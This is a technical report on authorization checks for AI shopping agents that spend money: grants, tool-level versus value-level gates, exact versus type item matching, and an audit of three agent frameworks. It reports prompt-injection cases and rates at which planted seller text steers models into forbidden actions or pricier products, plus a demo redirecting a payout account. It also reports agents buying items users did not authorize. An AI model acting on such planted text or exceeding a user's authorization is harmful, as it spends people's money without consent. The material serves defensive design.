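# Authorization checks on AI agents that spend money: item matching, amount limits and how to test them

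## How a purchase by an AI agent is authorized

An AI shopping agent is a language model with access to software tools that search shops, place orders and pay. A person describes a purchase in ordinary language and the agent makes it, often without asking for approval before paying. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in this kind of commerce, ranks agents by how much they do alone. A level 0 agent only gives advice. A level 1 agent can make the kinds of purchases a person has approved in advance, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. A level 2 agent transacts more broadly within a policy, and people review its activity periodically. At level 3, people set only goals and general constraints. From level 1 upward, software has to establish that the user authorized each particular purchase.

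An AI agent can have access to a user's account without being authorized to make a particular purchase. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The user approved an access token (data that a service accepts as evidence of permission) weeks earlier, and it still works at the checkout, while the instruction not to buy is never sent outside the company that runs the agent. Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do this particular thing. An agent with a valid token can pass authentication but fail authorization, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

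This report uses one invented purchase as its example from here on. A user asks an agent to buy one keyboard, item K-220, from seller S-7, for at most $90 including shipping and tax, within the next 24 hours. K-220 costs $79 and shipping costs $6, for a total of $85. The shop's keyboard category holds 40 items priced from $25 to $480. Software first turns the user's request into a stored record. The model then proposes an order, a check compares the order with the record, a payment tool runs, and an account balance changes. Different parties supply the data for these steps, and any of them can make a mistake.

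### The request and the grant

The first errors can be the user's own. "At most $90" leaves open whether shipping counts, and a product name may cover several models.

Software then turns the sentence into a grant, the stored record of what the user authorized. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, already has a specification that provides a pattern for such records. An application requests permission for one payment by listing its details. In the specification's example, a request for a bank transfer lists the amount (123.50), the currency (euros), the payee ("Merchant A") and the payee's account number. A purchase needs more fields than a bank transfer, because an agent could pay the right seller the right amount for the wrong item. The grant for the keyboard has seven fields.

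| Field | Value | A purchase that this field stops |
|---|---|---|
| Item | K-220 | A different keyboard from S-7 for $70 in all |
| Seller | S-7 | A K-220 from an unknown seller for $85 |
| Quantity | 1 | Two K-220s in a half-price sale, $85 with shipping |
| Highest total (the cap) | 90, including shipping and tax | One K-220 with $25 express shipping, $104 in all |
| Currency | US dollars | One K-220 for 85 pounds sterling, a smaller number than 90 but more money than $90 |
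| Expiry | 24 hours | The same order a week later, when the user has bought a keyboard elsewhere |
| Number of uses | 1 | A second K-220, ordered because the shop was slow to confirm the first |

If software compares the cap as a bare number, each purchase in the right-hand column satisfies every field except the one in its row. All seven fields are therefore necessary, because removing any one would allow the purchase in its row.

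No later check can catch a mistake in the grant itself. If the software records a cap of $900 when the user meant a lower one, a check that enforces $900 works correctly and the user can still lose money. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of Google's protocol for payments by agents, requires whoever verifies a payment to enforce the limits the user approved. It states explicitly that this requirement does not assume those limits capture what the user meant.

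Two proposals for protecting this step conflict. Luitel would have the agent's provider convert the request into enforceable limits, show the structured version to the user for approval before the agent starts, and keep the original wording so that an investigator can compare the two. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, would not let any part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, because planted text that corrupts an order could also corrupt the limits on it. A model that drafts the limits from the user's sentence breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule, even if the user then approves them. A form in which the user picks the product and types the limit satisfies both proposals. With a free-text request, the approval screen is the only safeguard against wrong limits, and it works only if the user reads the amount on it.

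### The tool call

The model now searches the shop and proposes an order through tool calls, each a structured request to run one tool with given values. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the sequence. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, and the model returns a call. The application's own code executes the call and sends the result back to the model, which either answers or makes further calls. Here, the model calls the tool *place order* with item K-220, seller S-7, quantity 1, total 85 and currency US dollars. Because the application executes the call, the model never accesses the account directly, and the application can refuse the order before placing it.

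OpenAI recommends a "strict mode", which makes every call conform to the tool's schema. The schema describes the fields a tool takes and the type of each. For the keyboard, a typical schema would ensure that the item is text and the total is a number, so an order for a $480 keyboard would also pass. Mellafe Zuvic makes the same point about bank details, noting that a schema can be used to reject a malformed account number but cannot be used to check whether a well-formed one belongs to a payee the user authorized.

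The values in the call come from whatever the model has read, including the user's request, search results and product pages. A page may give an old price, or a seller may hide instructions to the model in a product description, an attack called prompt injection. The model can also make mistakes on its own. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports the case of Matt Smith, an investor who received 72 eggs after an agent put four cartons of 18 in a shopping cart. Eggs were not on Smith's list, and the agent could not explain why it chose them. According to the agent, Smith checked out the cart himself. If so, the order relied on his approval at a point where an automatic check might have been used, and his approval did not prevent the mistake.

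### The gate

The gate is the code that compares a proposed tool call with the grant and allows or denies it before money moves. It is a function of three inputs:

gate(call, grant, current state) → allow or deny

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for agents that handle airline bookings. Its gates take the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database. They have no input for a grant because they encode an airline's policy, which is the same for every customer. A shopping gate needs the grant as an input because every user authorizes something different. The paper's gates don't call a model or write any data, so the same inputs always give the same verdict and an auditor can replay any decision.

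For the keyboard, the gate should allow the call if the item is K-220, the seller is S-7, the quantity is 1, the total is at most 90, the currency is US dollars, fewer than 24 hours have passed, and the agent has not yet used the grant. Otherwise, it should deny the call. The time, the count of past uses and the seller's quote for this order are part of the current state. The developer can write the comparison incorrectly, and the system that supplies the state can supply wrong values. The total needs particular care because, if the gate takes it from the tool call, it is comparing the cap with a number that the model wrote.

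The state can matter even more when the user authorizes a rule and leaves the amount open. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a design for limiting an agent to its task, the user asks for the cheapest item under a certain price and gives a bank account to pay, but no payment amount. A verifier at the bank's server traces the transfer back through the earlier steps. It checks that the shop signed the product list, that the cheapest item passed the price test and went into the cart, and that the cart total equals the transfer amount. The verifier rejects a transfer of any other amount or to any other account.

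A gate checks whether the user authorized a purchase, so it doesn't need to predict what the user would like. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, singles out as dangerous those items that match the user's taste exactly but that the evidence doesn't justify buying unprompted. The buyer of the K-220 might love a better keyboard for $88, but purchasing it would still be an out-of-scope call, meaning one that the grant does not cover. The agent can ask the user first.

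### Tools that enforce rules and tools that do not

Once the gate allows a call, the payment tool runs. Without the gate, a permissive tool would carry out any well-formed call, even one that breaks the rules in the model's instructions. Other tools enforce their own rules and return an error when a call breaks them.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, has some rules that the software enforces and others that the agent must check itself. If the agent tries to pay with a method missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. If it enters the wrong number of paid bags on a flight, the tool books them anyway, even though the airline's written policy sets the free allowance. The policy, as reproduced in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, states that the booking software does not check certain rules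 and that the agent must check them before the call.

The warning is not enough. When Reddy and colleagues ran the airline tasks from the benchmark's successor with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78% of the failures they observed left the database in a wrong state without any tool returning an error. In these cases, the operator sees a transcript without errors and a positive final message. A newer model, gpt-5.2, did better on the tasks, but the gates still rejected at least one of its calls in 43 of 250 trials. That figure is an upper bound on the trials in which the gates caught a real violation, because the researchers' audit found that one gate mostly blocked legitimate changes.

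Permissiveness is not necessarily a fault in a payment tool. A card processor has no information about whether the user wanted a K-220, and it would be useless if it refused every order it could not interpret. But because the payment tool is permissive, the gate may be the last check of the order against the user's wishes.

After the tool runs, the seller and the payment service supply the remaining data, which are the order, the final amount and the entry on the statement. The final amount can differ from the quote if the seller adds tax or a fee late. In the case of the unwanted shirt, Luitel notes that the retailer's record of the order, the provider's record of the instruction and the payment service's record of the charge may all be accurate, yet nothing in them connects the charge to the task. Luitel proposes that the retailer receive the signed authorization record and check the purchase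 against it at the checkout.

### The confused deputy and complete checking

This arrangement, in which one party's words trigger the use of another party's authority, has a history in computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, was stored in a directory called SYSX. The engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. SYSX also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to it, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

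*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the pattern by four conditions: one party lacks a privilege, a second party (the deputy) has it, the first sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. In a purchase, the deputy is the agent's software, which holds the user's payment details. A seller has no right to charge the user for a $480 keyboard, but text on the seller's page can lead the model to propose that order, and the software can then pay for it. The egg order does not fit the definition because no outsider asked for eggs, but a gate would treat both cases the same way. Mellafe Zuvic observes that planted text and a tampered model both end in a proposed tool call, so the same check contains either attack.

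Hardy traces the problem to a program that had authority from two sources and could not keep them separate. His remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies one file and permits its use, so the compiler never handles a file name. OpenAI gives developers similar advice to improve reliability. If the application already knows which order to refund, the refund tool should not take an order number as input, and code should supply it instead. A shopping tool built this way would let the model trigger the purchase of K-220 from S-7 but not choose another item or seller. The price would still need a check, because the seller can change it.

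*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Applied to purchases, this means checking every tool call that can spend money. A single approval at the start of a session is not enough, and neither is a check on the order tool if the agent can also pay through a saved card in a web browser. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of reusing earlier decisions, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. They advise designers to list what is permitted and refuse everything else, because an error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate and soon draws a complaint, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

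### Gates that are coarser than the grant

The operating system at Tymshare checked the compiler's authority before it opened the billing file, so complete mediation would not have protected the file. The check allowed the write because it compared the request with a licence that covered a whole directory, although the compiler needed to write only one file.

A shopping gate can fail in the same way. If it reads only the category of the item in the tool call, it must give the K-220 and the $480 keyboard the same verdict. If it allows both, it makes a wrong allow, letting through a call that the grant does not cover. If it denies both, it makes a wrong denial, refusing the purchase the user asked for. Writing the comparison more carefully cannot fix this, because the category does not distinguish the two orders. More generally, a gate is defective when it is coarser than the grant, because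 whenever the grant distinguishes two calls and the gate does not, the gate is wrong about one of them.

A gate can also be too strict. A gate that required a total of exactly $85 would block the K-220 if shipping rose to $8, even though the new total of $87 is within the cap.

Whether a comparison is too coarse therefore depends on the grant. If the user had asked for "any keyboard from this shop, up to $90 in all", it would be right to compare the category, along with the shop, the total and the remaining fields. The retail rules that Yao and colleagues wrote for *τ-bench* include a category rule like this, under which a customer may exchange a delivered item only for another of the same product type, such as one water bottle for a different one. A gate that required the identical item would refuse exchanges that the rule permits.

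## Gates that check only which tool is called

A tool-level check, the coarsest kind of gate, checks only the name of the tool in a call. The developer lists the tools the agent may use, and the gate allows any call to a tool on the list. The agent needs *place order* to buy the K-220 keyboard, so the list has to include it. The gate then allows every order the model proposes, whether for the K-220, the $480 keyboard or a television from another seller. A value-level check also compares the values in the call, such as the item, the seller and the total, with the grant.

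Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes "capability gating" from "per-call authorization". Capability gating is static, because the developer decides in advance which tools the agent can use. Per-call authorization has to run for each call, because two calls to the same tool can differ in everything that matters to the user.

Tool-level checks are still useful. An agent without a refund tool cannot issue a refund, whatever instructions a seller hides in a web page, and an agent that only compares prices needs no payment tool. But a tool-level check is not enough for an agent whose job is to buy things.

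A more elaborate tool-level check does not change this. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes an audit that compares each call with a plan of the task. The audit blocks calls to tools outside the plan and calls to planned tools made too early, so an agent could not pay before finishing the steps that lead up to payment. A separate test compares the call's parameters with the limits in the plan. An order for the $480 keyboard, placed at the right moment, would pass the tool checks and fail only the parameter test. The audit flags calls that fail this test but does not block them. Flagging may be reasonable where the limits are approximate, but a grant gives exact limits, so a shopping gate can deny the call outright.

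### Why a schema does not fill the gap

Developers usually combine the list of tools with a schema, which rejects malformed values. Four calls show what each check contributes.

| Proposed call | List of tools | Schema | Comparison with the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Send money* to an unknown account, with only *search* and *place order* on the list | Denies | Not reached | Not reached |
| *Place order* for the K-220, with "about eighty" as the total | Allows | Rejects | Not reached |
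| *Place order* for the $480 keyboard, with 480 as the total | Allows | Accepts | Denies |
| *Place order* for one K-220 from S-7, with 85 as the total | Allows | Accepts | Allows |

The software needs a list of approved accounts to tell which ones it may pay. Stricter rules about the format of account numbers would not help. International bank account numbers include check digits that expose most typing errors, but a thief's account is real, so its number has correct check digits too.

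A developer could put such a list into the schema. Schemas can restrict a field to certain values or set a maximum, so software could generate one for each grant, with K-220 as the only permitted item and 90 as the highest total. Rejecting calls that break this schema would be a value-level check, although the model would still supply the total. An ordinary schema serves every user of the tool, so it must accept every item in the shop.

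### The audit of three frameworks

Many developers use a framework for the code that turns a model's output into a running tool. In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited three such frameworks. Two of them, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, are general libraries for building software on language models. The third, the Stripe Agent Toolkit from the payments company Stripe, lets an agent operate a business's Stripe account, for example to refund a customer.

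Mellafe Zuvic asked whether the framework checks the actual argument values after the model proposes a call and before the tool takes effect. To count, the check had to be on by default, deterministic and fail-closed, meaning it denies the call if anything goes wrong during the check. The audit covers fixed snapshots of the code, known as commits, so anyone can repeat it.

**LangChain and LangGraph** (commits 00ad96c and bdb323e). In LangChain's classic design, a parser extracts a tool name and an input from the model's output. A dispatcher looks up the name in a table and runs the matching tool. LangGraph performs the same lookup in a component called ToolNode. In both, shared code usually validates the shape of the input before running the tool. Mellafe Zuvic found no default step between validation and execution that checks the input's values against a policy. Developers can attach callbacks,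 functions that run at set points, but these are meant for observing calls and can't dependably stop them.

In **LlamaIndex** (version 0.14.23, commit 520aa4e), the dispatcher checks that the tool the model named exists, then runs it with the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, the framework returns a "not found" result to the model and records no security event, so an operator could miss an attempt to use a forbidden tool.

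The **Stripe Agent Toolkit** (commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6) relies on a list of permitted actions and the permissions of the business's API key, the credential that gives software access to the account. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency, customer, price and quantity that the model supplied. If the key permits refunds, nothing in the toolkit's public code compares the size of a refund with what the business authorized.

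All three therefore have tool-level checks by default, and none has a default value-level check that meets Mellafe Zuvic's definition.

### One payout, with and without a value check

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with real LangChain code and a simulated merchant. The merchant's agent had one tool for issuing refunds and another for changing the merchant's payout account. A script stood in for a compromised model and always proposed a call to change that account to *acct_ATTACKER_999*. LangChain's normal dispatch ran the tool, which made the change.

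Mellafe Zuvic then sent the identical call through ScopeGate, a gate the researcher had designed. ScopeGate's list of verified accounts contained only *acct_MERCHANT_001*, so it denied the call and the tool never ran. A list of permitted tools would not have stopped the call, because the agent was allowed to change the payout account. A companion script reproduced the unguarded result in LlamaIndex.

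The script shows how the framework handles a bad call, but not how often models propose one. For that, Mellafe Zuvic draws on a separate test of 27 models, in which planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a business might choose for large volumes of work, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for gemini-3.1-pro-preview to 100% for gpt-4o-mini.

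The wording of the planted text also mattered. In a paired comparison, glm-4.7 attempted the forbidden action in 28% of trials when the text asked for it crudely, and in all of them when the text made it look like part of the job. These are rates of attempts in a sandbox, using one researcher's collection of attacks, so they are poor estimates of how often real agents would lose money. But they make it hard to justify relying on the model to refuse.

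### Leaving the check to the integrator

Mellafe Zuvic's audit covered only public source code. It did not test any live service or examine the software on Stripe's own servers. The paper describes a design that leaves the check to the integrator, the developer who builds an application on the framework. It does not claim that any of the frameworks has a security vulnerability. Integrators can add a check, but the audit does not estimate how many do. Mellafe Zuvic also built the gate that the paper recommends, though readers can verify the findings themselves using the pinned commits.

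This division of work is reasonable because a general framework has no record of what a user authorized and cannot infer what a tool's arguments mean. A field called "amount" might hold dollars, cents or grams. The integrator knows which field holds the price, where the grant is stored and whether the business lets its agents refund $20 without asking. A single limit set by LangChain would be wrong for most of its users.

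That argument explains why the framework cannot write the policy, but not why a payment tool should run without one. A framework could refuse to run any tool marked as spending money until the integrator attaches a check. LangChain already supports part of this. Since version 1.4.0, released on 1 September 2026, it has passed along labels that mark a tool as destructive, which developers can use to require approval, according to LangChain's *Changelog* (2026). Some integrators would attach a check that allows everything, but a reviewer could find that decision in the code, whereas a missing check is easy to overlook. For tools that move money, refusing by default seems worth the inconvenience.

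### Changes since June 2026

LlamaIndex released version 0.14.23, the audited version, on 24 June. The next release of its core package, on 19 August, added no authorization or approval step, according to LlamaIndex's *ChangeLog* (2026). The only listed change to tool parameters corrects which ones the schema marks as required.

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes a component that pauses selected tool calls for a person to approve, edit or reject. The developer has to list the tools by name, and calls to any other tool run without review. From version 1.3.3, the developer can also supply a function that uses a call's arguments to determine whether to pause it. In the keyboard example, this function could pause any order that differs from the grant, which would make it a value-level check with a person making the final decision.

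LangChain runs the function again after the user answers. If the second run doesn't call for a pause, the tool runs and LangChain ignores the answer, even a rejection. Suppose the function looks up the shop's current price and pauses a $104 order because it is over the limit. The user rejects the order, but the price falls to $88, which is under the limit, before the agent resumes, so the order goes through. The function should therefore depend only on data that cannot change between the two runs.

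LangChain 1.5.0 added a component, still in beta, that uses a model to classify tool calls and blocks those classified as risky. The developer has to choose the model and configure the component. Checking for risk is also different from checking authorization, since a $104 order for a K-220 with express shipping looks harmless but exceeds the user's cap.

Stripe has gone furthest towards protection by default. According to its *Migration Guide*, version 0.7.0 of the toolkit dropped the list of permitted actions. The toolkit now fetches its tools from a Stripe server, which provides only those that the API key's permissions allow. The two commits in the audit, labelled "classic" and "main", probably correspond to the old and new designs. If so, more of the new design runs on servers that the audit did not cover.

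Stripe now lets businesses tag an API key as belonging to an agent. Its *API keys* guide states that a tagged key has the same permissions as any other restricted key but is automatically subject to approval rules. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists the actions that a person must approve by default: refunds, payouts, outbound payments and transfers, currency conversions and subscription cancellations. The business can edit or delete these rules, or add conditions such as an amount above which a refund needs approval. Stripe's *Changelog* (2026) dates the public preview of these controls to April, before the audit, but they were not part of the code that Mellafe Zuvic read. From December 2026, Stripe's server for agents will stop accepting untagged keys, although users will still be able to connect an agent by logging in.

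Stripe can set such defaults because it knows what its own operations do. The guide to its server for the *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a standard for connecting models to tools, lists one tool, *stripe_api_write*, that can create a coupon, cancel a subscription or refund a customer. A check on the tool's name would have to treat all three the same way. Stripe instead uses the action inside the call to decide whether a person must confirm it.

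Under the default rules, the reviewer still has to notice when an amount or recipient is wrong. The rules may also not cover the change of account in Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration. According to the API keys guide, the defaults cover changes to account configuration, but the list on the approvals page does not include a change of bank account. An administrator can add a rule for it. All of these rules protect businesses that use Stripe, so the developer of a shopping agent still has to write the check that compares an order with the buyer's grant.

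## Item checks that match the type instead of the item

A developer who writes this comparison has to decide how the gate recognizes the right item. A type match accepts any item of the authorized kind, here any keyboard. An exact match accepts only the item identified in the grant. In code, the difference is one line:

```
# Type match: wrong for this grant
def item_ok(call, grant):
    return catalogue[call.item].category == catalogue[grant.item].category

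# Exact match
def item_ok(call, grant):
    return call.seller == grant.seller and call.item == grant.item
```

The type match looks up both items in the shop's catalogue and compares their categories. The exact match compares the item numbers. It also compares the sellers, because another shop could use the number K-220 for a toaster.

| Proposed order from S-7 | Type match | Type match and $90 cap | Exact match and $90 cap |
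|---|---|---|---|
| The K-220, $85 in all | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| A different keyboard, $70 in all | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) | Denies |
| The $480 keyboard | Allows (wrong) | Denies | Denies |
| A mouse, $30 in all | Denies | Denies | Denies |

All 40 keyboards in the shop pass the type match, and 39 of them are unauthorized. A working $90 cap blocks the expensive ones, but with shipping at $6, every keyboard priced at $84 or less still passes. The cap limits the loss to $90, which may be tolerable for a keyboard that the buyer can return. It helps less with an ink cartridge that fits a different printer, because the buyer can't use the cartridge even if its price is acceptable.

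A check that matches only the item's type is easy to overlook because it never refuses an authorized purchase, so users have nothing to complain about. A developer who tries the gate with the K-220 and then with a mouse will see it correctly approve the first and refuse the second. Only an order for a different keyboard within the amount limit exposes the defect, so scripted tests should include one.

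### How a type match gets into a gate

Sometimes the grant holds only a category. The user asked for the K-220, but the software that recorded the request had no field for an item number and saved only "keyboard". The gate then has no item number to compare, so the developer has to fix the software that writes the grant.

In other systems the user confirms a specific item, but the payment tool looks up the confirmation by category:

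```
approvals.find(user, category = "keyboard", status = "approved")
```

Suppose the user confirms the K-220 keyboard at $85, and the software files the approval under "keyboard". The K-220 then sells out. The model picks a $70 keyboard instead and calls the payment tool, which searches for an approved keyboard purchase, finds the confirmation for the K-220 and pays. Anyone who reads the log sees an approval followed by a payment, and has to compare the item numbers to notice that the two are for different keyboards.

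*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the same mismatch in a system that updates numbered tickets. A request would change ticket 99, but the only approval is for ticket 42. Nobody has revoked the approval and neither ticket has changed, so the request passes a check that the approval is still current. The example is illustrative, but Santos-Grueiro also counts 12 published security advisories in which an approval did not cover what the software did.

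Santos-Grueiro's remedy is an approval that specifies the whole action, including the target, the operation and a digest. The digest is a short code computed from the request's contents, and it changes if they change. For a purchase, the contents would be the item, seller, quantity and total. An order for another keyboard would have a different digest, so the search would find no approval for it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) make the general point in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval can be used for a different call if it specifies only a session or a tool.

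Loose name matching has a similar effect. A developer who doesn't trust the item numbers might check whether the product's name contains "K-220", but that test also accepts a "K-220 Pro" and a "Wrist rest for K-220".

Matching items by meaning is no more reliable than matching them by text. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) used language models to score how well a shopping cart fits the user's request. When the request named only a category, every candidate product scored low, so a threshold strict enough to detect attacks also rejected many legitimate carts. They kept the score as a secondary signal and based their main defense on identifiers and arithmetic.

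A catalogue can also substitute a different version of the item before the gate runs. According to Shopify, the online shop software company, its catalogue returns the closest version of a product if none fits all the options in the request. It drops options from the end of the list until something matches, then labels the result "fallback" instead of "match". A request for a black keyboard with a US layout could return a black one with a German layout. Software that ignores the label may record the German version in the grant, and even an exact item check will then approve the wrong keyboard.

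### Variants that share an identifier

A single item number can cover several items. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a standard that shops can use to share their products with software agents. Its *Catalog Capability* (2026) defines a product as a catalogue entry with one or more variants. A variant is what a person buys, with the options already chosen and its own price and availability. PayPal's shopping cart format similarly has one field for the variant and another for the parent item that groups it with others.

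Suppose the shop used K-220 as the parent number for two keyboard variants, K-220-US at $79 and K-220-DE at $84, instead of a single keyboard. A gate that compares parent numbers would accept either variant, and both would be within the cap. The code would test whether two identifiers are equal, so it would look like an exact match, but it would be a type match with a small category.

A shop's own stock code, or SKU, does not always solve this, because UCP's *Catalog Lookup Capability* allows several variants to share one. It also labels how a lookup arrived at each variant. "Exact" means that the identifier belongs to that variant, and "featured" means that the shop chose the variant to represent a product, as happens when an agent looks up a parent number. The gate should therefore compare variant IDs. According to UCP, the variant ID from the catalogue should match the item ID that the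 checkout expects, so the gate can read it directly from the order.

Models also have to distinguish an item from its type. *SkillMAS* (2026), a method for improving teams of agents, produced written instructions for handling orders. The instructions require the agent to list item IDs and product IDs separately, and to treat the attributes a customer requested as strict requirements that come before price or similarity. If an agent orders the German layout by mistake, that is a model error, and the gate is defective only if it lets the order through.

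### The nearest evidence

No published study appears to isolate type matching in a purchase gate. The closest example of an unauthorized purchase comes from *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), which introduces a defense called AuthGraph. AuthGraph builds one graph of the steps the user's request permits, using only the request and the list of tools. It builds a second graph of what the agent did and where it got each value, and blocks calls that do not fit the first graph.

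In one AuthGraph case, a user asked an agent to compare four old discounts, refund the best one and buy a MacBook again with that code. An attacker had planted text to make the agent add a pencil set, item P020, to the cart. The plan included the tool that adds products to the cart, so a tool-level check would have allowed the call. AuthGraph blocked it because P020 could not be derived from a request for a MacBook.

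In this case, an unauthorized item reached an authorized tool. The case does not show how well a type match works, because a pencil set and a laptop are different types of item, so a category check would also have denied the unauthorized one.

Another case from Wang and colleagues is a better parallel, though it involves no money. The user wanted the agent to star (publicly bookmark) a particular GitHub code repository, and the attacker wanted it to star a different one. A check that accepted any repository would have allowed the call. AuthGraph blocked the call because the repository's name didn't match the one in the user's request.

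AuthGraph's check still doesn't require an exact match for every value. If a value should come from a particular tool, AuthGraph first searches that tool's output for it. Any keyboard in a shop's search results would pass this test, including one the model picked by mistake. But checking where values come from does stop many attacks. In a standard set of tests with GPT-4o, an older model, attacks succeeded 1% of the time against the full system and 18% without the check on values.

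Louck and colleagues measured how easily a seller can steer a model from one product to a more expensive one of the same kind. The seller's page contains a false statement, for example that the cheaper product is discontinued and the more expensive one replaces it. The statement isn't an instruction, so training a model to ignore planted commands does not help much. In 90 scenarios, gemini-3.1-flash-lite chose the more expensive product 73% of the time. The rate was 41% for gpt-5.5 and about 1% for claude-opus-5.

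The researchers ran 68 of the resulting carts through checks that compare a cart with the shop's listing. The checks rejected none, because every cart held a real product at its listed price. The users' requests allowed more than one product, so the orders did not clearly violate them. But the same false statement could work on an agent whose user had chosen the K-220. The agent would then order the supposed successor, which a type match would allow and an exact match would deny.

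A spending cap only partly makes up for an item check that matches just the type. In a related test, a tight spending limit rejected all 567 orders that sellers had steered towards a more expensive product, but with a generous budget for the category, the same orders were left for the user to confirm. Neither limit would catch a seller who promotes a worse keyboard at the same price.

### When the user wants a category

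An exact match is the wrong check for a request such as "any keyboard under $90", which authorizes a whole group of products.

The case for flexible item checks is strongest for groceries, because shops run out of things and a household would rather have another brand of milk than none. Stripe's *Agentic payments for marketplaces* describes a refrigerator that orders food from a fictional shop. The household sets its preferred brands, dietary requirements, acceptable substitutions and weekly spending limit. Its policy can permit certain categories and exclude particular items. If every missing brand required a new approval, the refrigerator would save its owners little work, and they might start approving requests without reading them.

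The same design lets the household set stricter rules for urgent orders placed by the refrigerator. The agent may then buy only approved items, on a lower budget, and may not accept substitutions automatically. In Stripe's example, the usual milk is unavailable and the shop offers a larger carton, which raises the total from $23.84 to $26.10. If the new order breaks the household's policy, the agent has to find another eligible product, drop the milk, choose cheaper delivery or ask.

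Companies also need to authorize purchases by category. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes a procurement scenario in which buying from a software vendor that has not passed a security review requires an exception from the chief financial officer. The exception covers categories of purchase rather than specific items, but it specifies the employee, the vendor, the currency, the maximum amount, and the start and end times.

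A category may still leave out what matters about the product. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling purchases by agents, describes an order from an approved merchant within a $60 limit. The merchant ships exactly what the agent ordered, but the 65-watt product does not meet the user's specification. A grant for "any keyboard" could fail the same way if the user needs a US layout and the record has no field for layout.

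Agents often need less freedom for repeat orders than it may seem. Someone who wants the same coffee every month has chosen an item, and only the date and price will vary. The design by Kodathala and colleagues lets a user approve similar future calls, but the approval fixes every value except those it explicitly allows to vary within a limit. For example, the amount can vary up to a cap while the recipient and account stay fixed. Applied to shopping, this would let the price of the coffee change but prevent the agent from buying tea instead.

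### Recording substitutes explicitly

When a user will accept a few alternatives, the simplest solution is to list them. AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, does this in its *Checkout Mandate*, where each line of a grant has a quantity and a list called *acceptable_items*. A product matches the line only if its ID is on the list. One example authorizes a single shoe item, in red or blue, and one sock item. A cart with the socks and either color of shoe passes, but a cart with both colors or without the socks fails.

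For the keyboard, the user might accept a K-225 if the K-220 sells out. The list would then hold both numbers, with a quantity of 1, and the gate would check whether the order's item is on it. An exact match for one product is the same check with only one number on the list.

A list of item IDs is also safer than a category that currently contains the same products, because the shop decides what counts as a keyboard and can add products or relabel old ones after the user has approved the purchase. The IDs on the list don't change, but they have to be specific enough to distinguish variants. AP2 notes that an item's ID will often be its SKU, which is a problem if several variants share one. Its example of a complete grant avoids this by using an ID that includes the shoe's color and size.

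Orders with several lines need careful matching. Suppose a grant has one line for a keyboard that can be a K-220 or a K-225, and another for a keyboard that must be a K-220. The cart contains one of each model. A simple program might assign the K-220 to the flexible line, find that the K-225 does not fit the strict line, and deny an authorized order.

AP2 suggests treating the problem as a flow through a network. Each line of the grant can send out as many units as its quantity, but only to products on its list. Each product can receive as many units as the cart contains. The program finds the largest total flow, and the cart passes if

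largest flow = total quantity in the grant = total quantity in the cart

In the two-keyboard example, all three numbers are 2 once the K-225 goes to the flexible line. The check would fail if the cart also held a mouse, because its total would be 3, or if a keyboard were missing, because its total would be 1.

A gate can support named items, lists and categories, provided the grant records which kind of permission the user gave:

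```
def item_ok(call, grant):
    if call.seller != grant.seller:
        return False
    if grant.items:      # one item, or a list of substitutes
        return call.item in grant.items
    if grant.rule:       # the user approved a kind of item
        return fits(catalogue[call.item], grant.rule)
    return False         # no item and no rule: deny
```

The rule for "any keyboard" would contain the category and any other requirements, such as the layout. The code uses this rule only if the user approved a rule rather than a specific product, so a request for the K-220 never becomes permission to buy a similar product.

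This fits the conditions that Santos-Grueiro sets for standing permissions such as "Allow Always". The system has to record a scope that covers everything in the request, and derive from that scope a separate approval for each exact action. A shopping agent with permission to buy any keyboard would get an approval for the keyboard it chose. It could not use that approval to buy a different keyboard, which would itself have to satisfy the rule.

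### Merchant category codes

Payment cards have long had a coarse check of this sort. Each shop that accepts cards has a four-digit merchant category code for its main line of business, such as 5732 for electronics stores or 5411 for supermarkets. The payment request includes this code, and the card's issuer can decline any payment outside a permitted set of codes. Employers use such limits to block company cards at casinos, and a user could restrict an agent's card in the same way.

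The code describes the shop, so checking it is even less precise than matching the item's type. If S-7 is an electronics store, a card restricted to code 5732 can buy any of its 40 keyboards, or a television. The restriction can also block a legitimate order. If a supermarket sells the K-220, the card would not work there because the supermarket has a different code.

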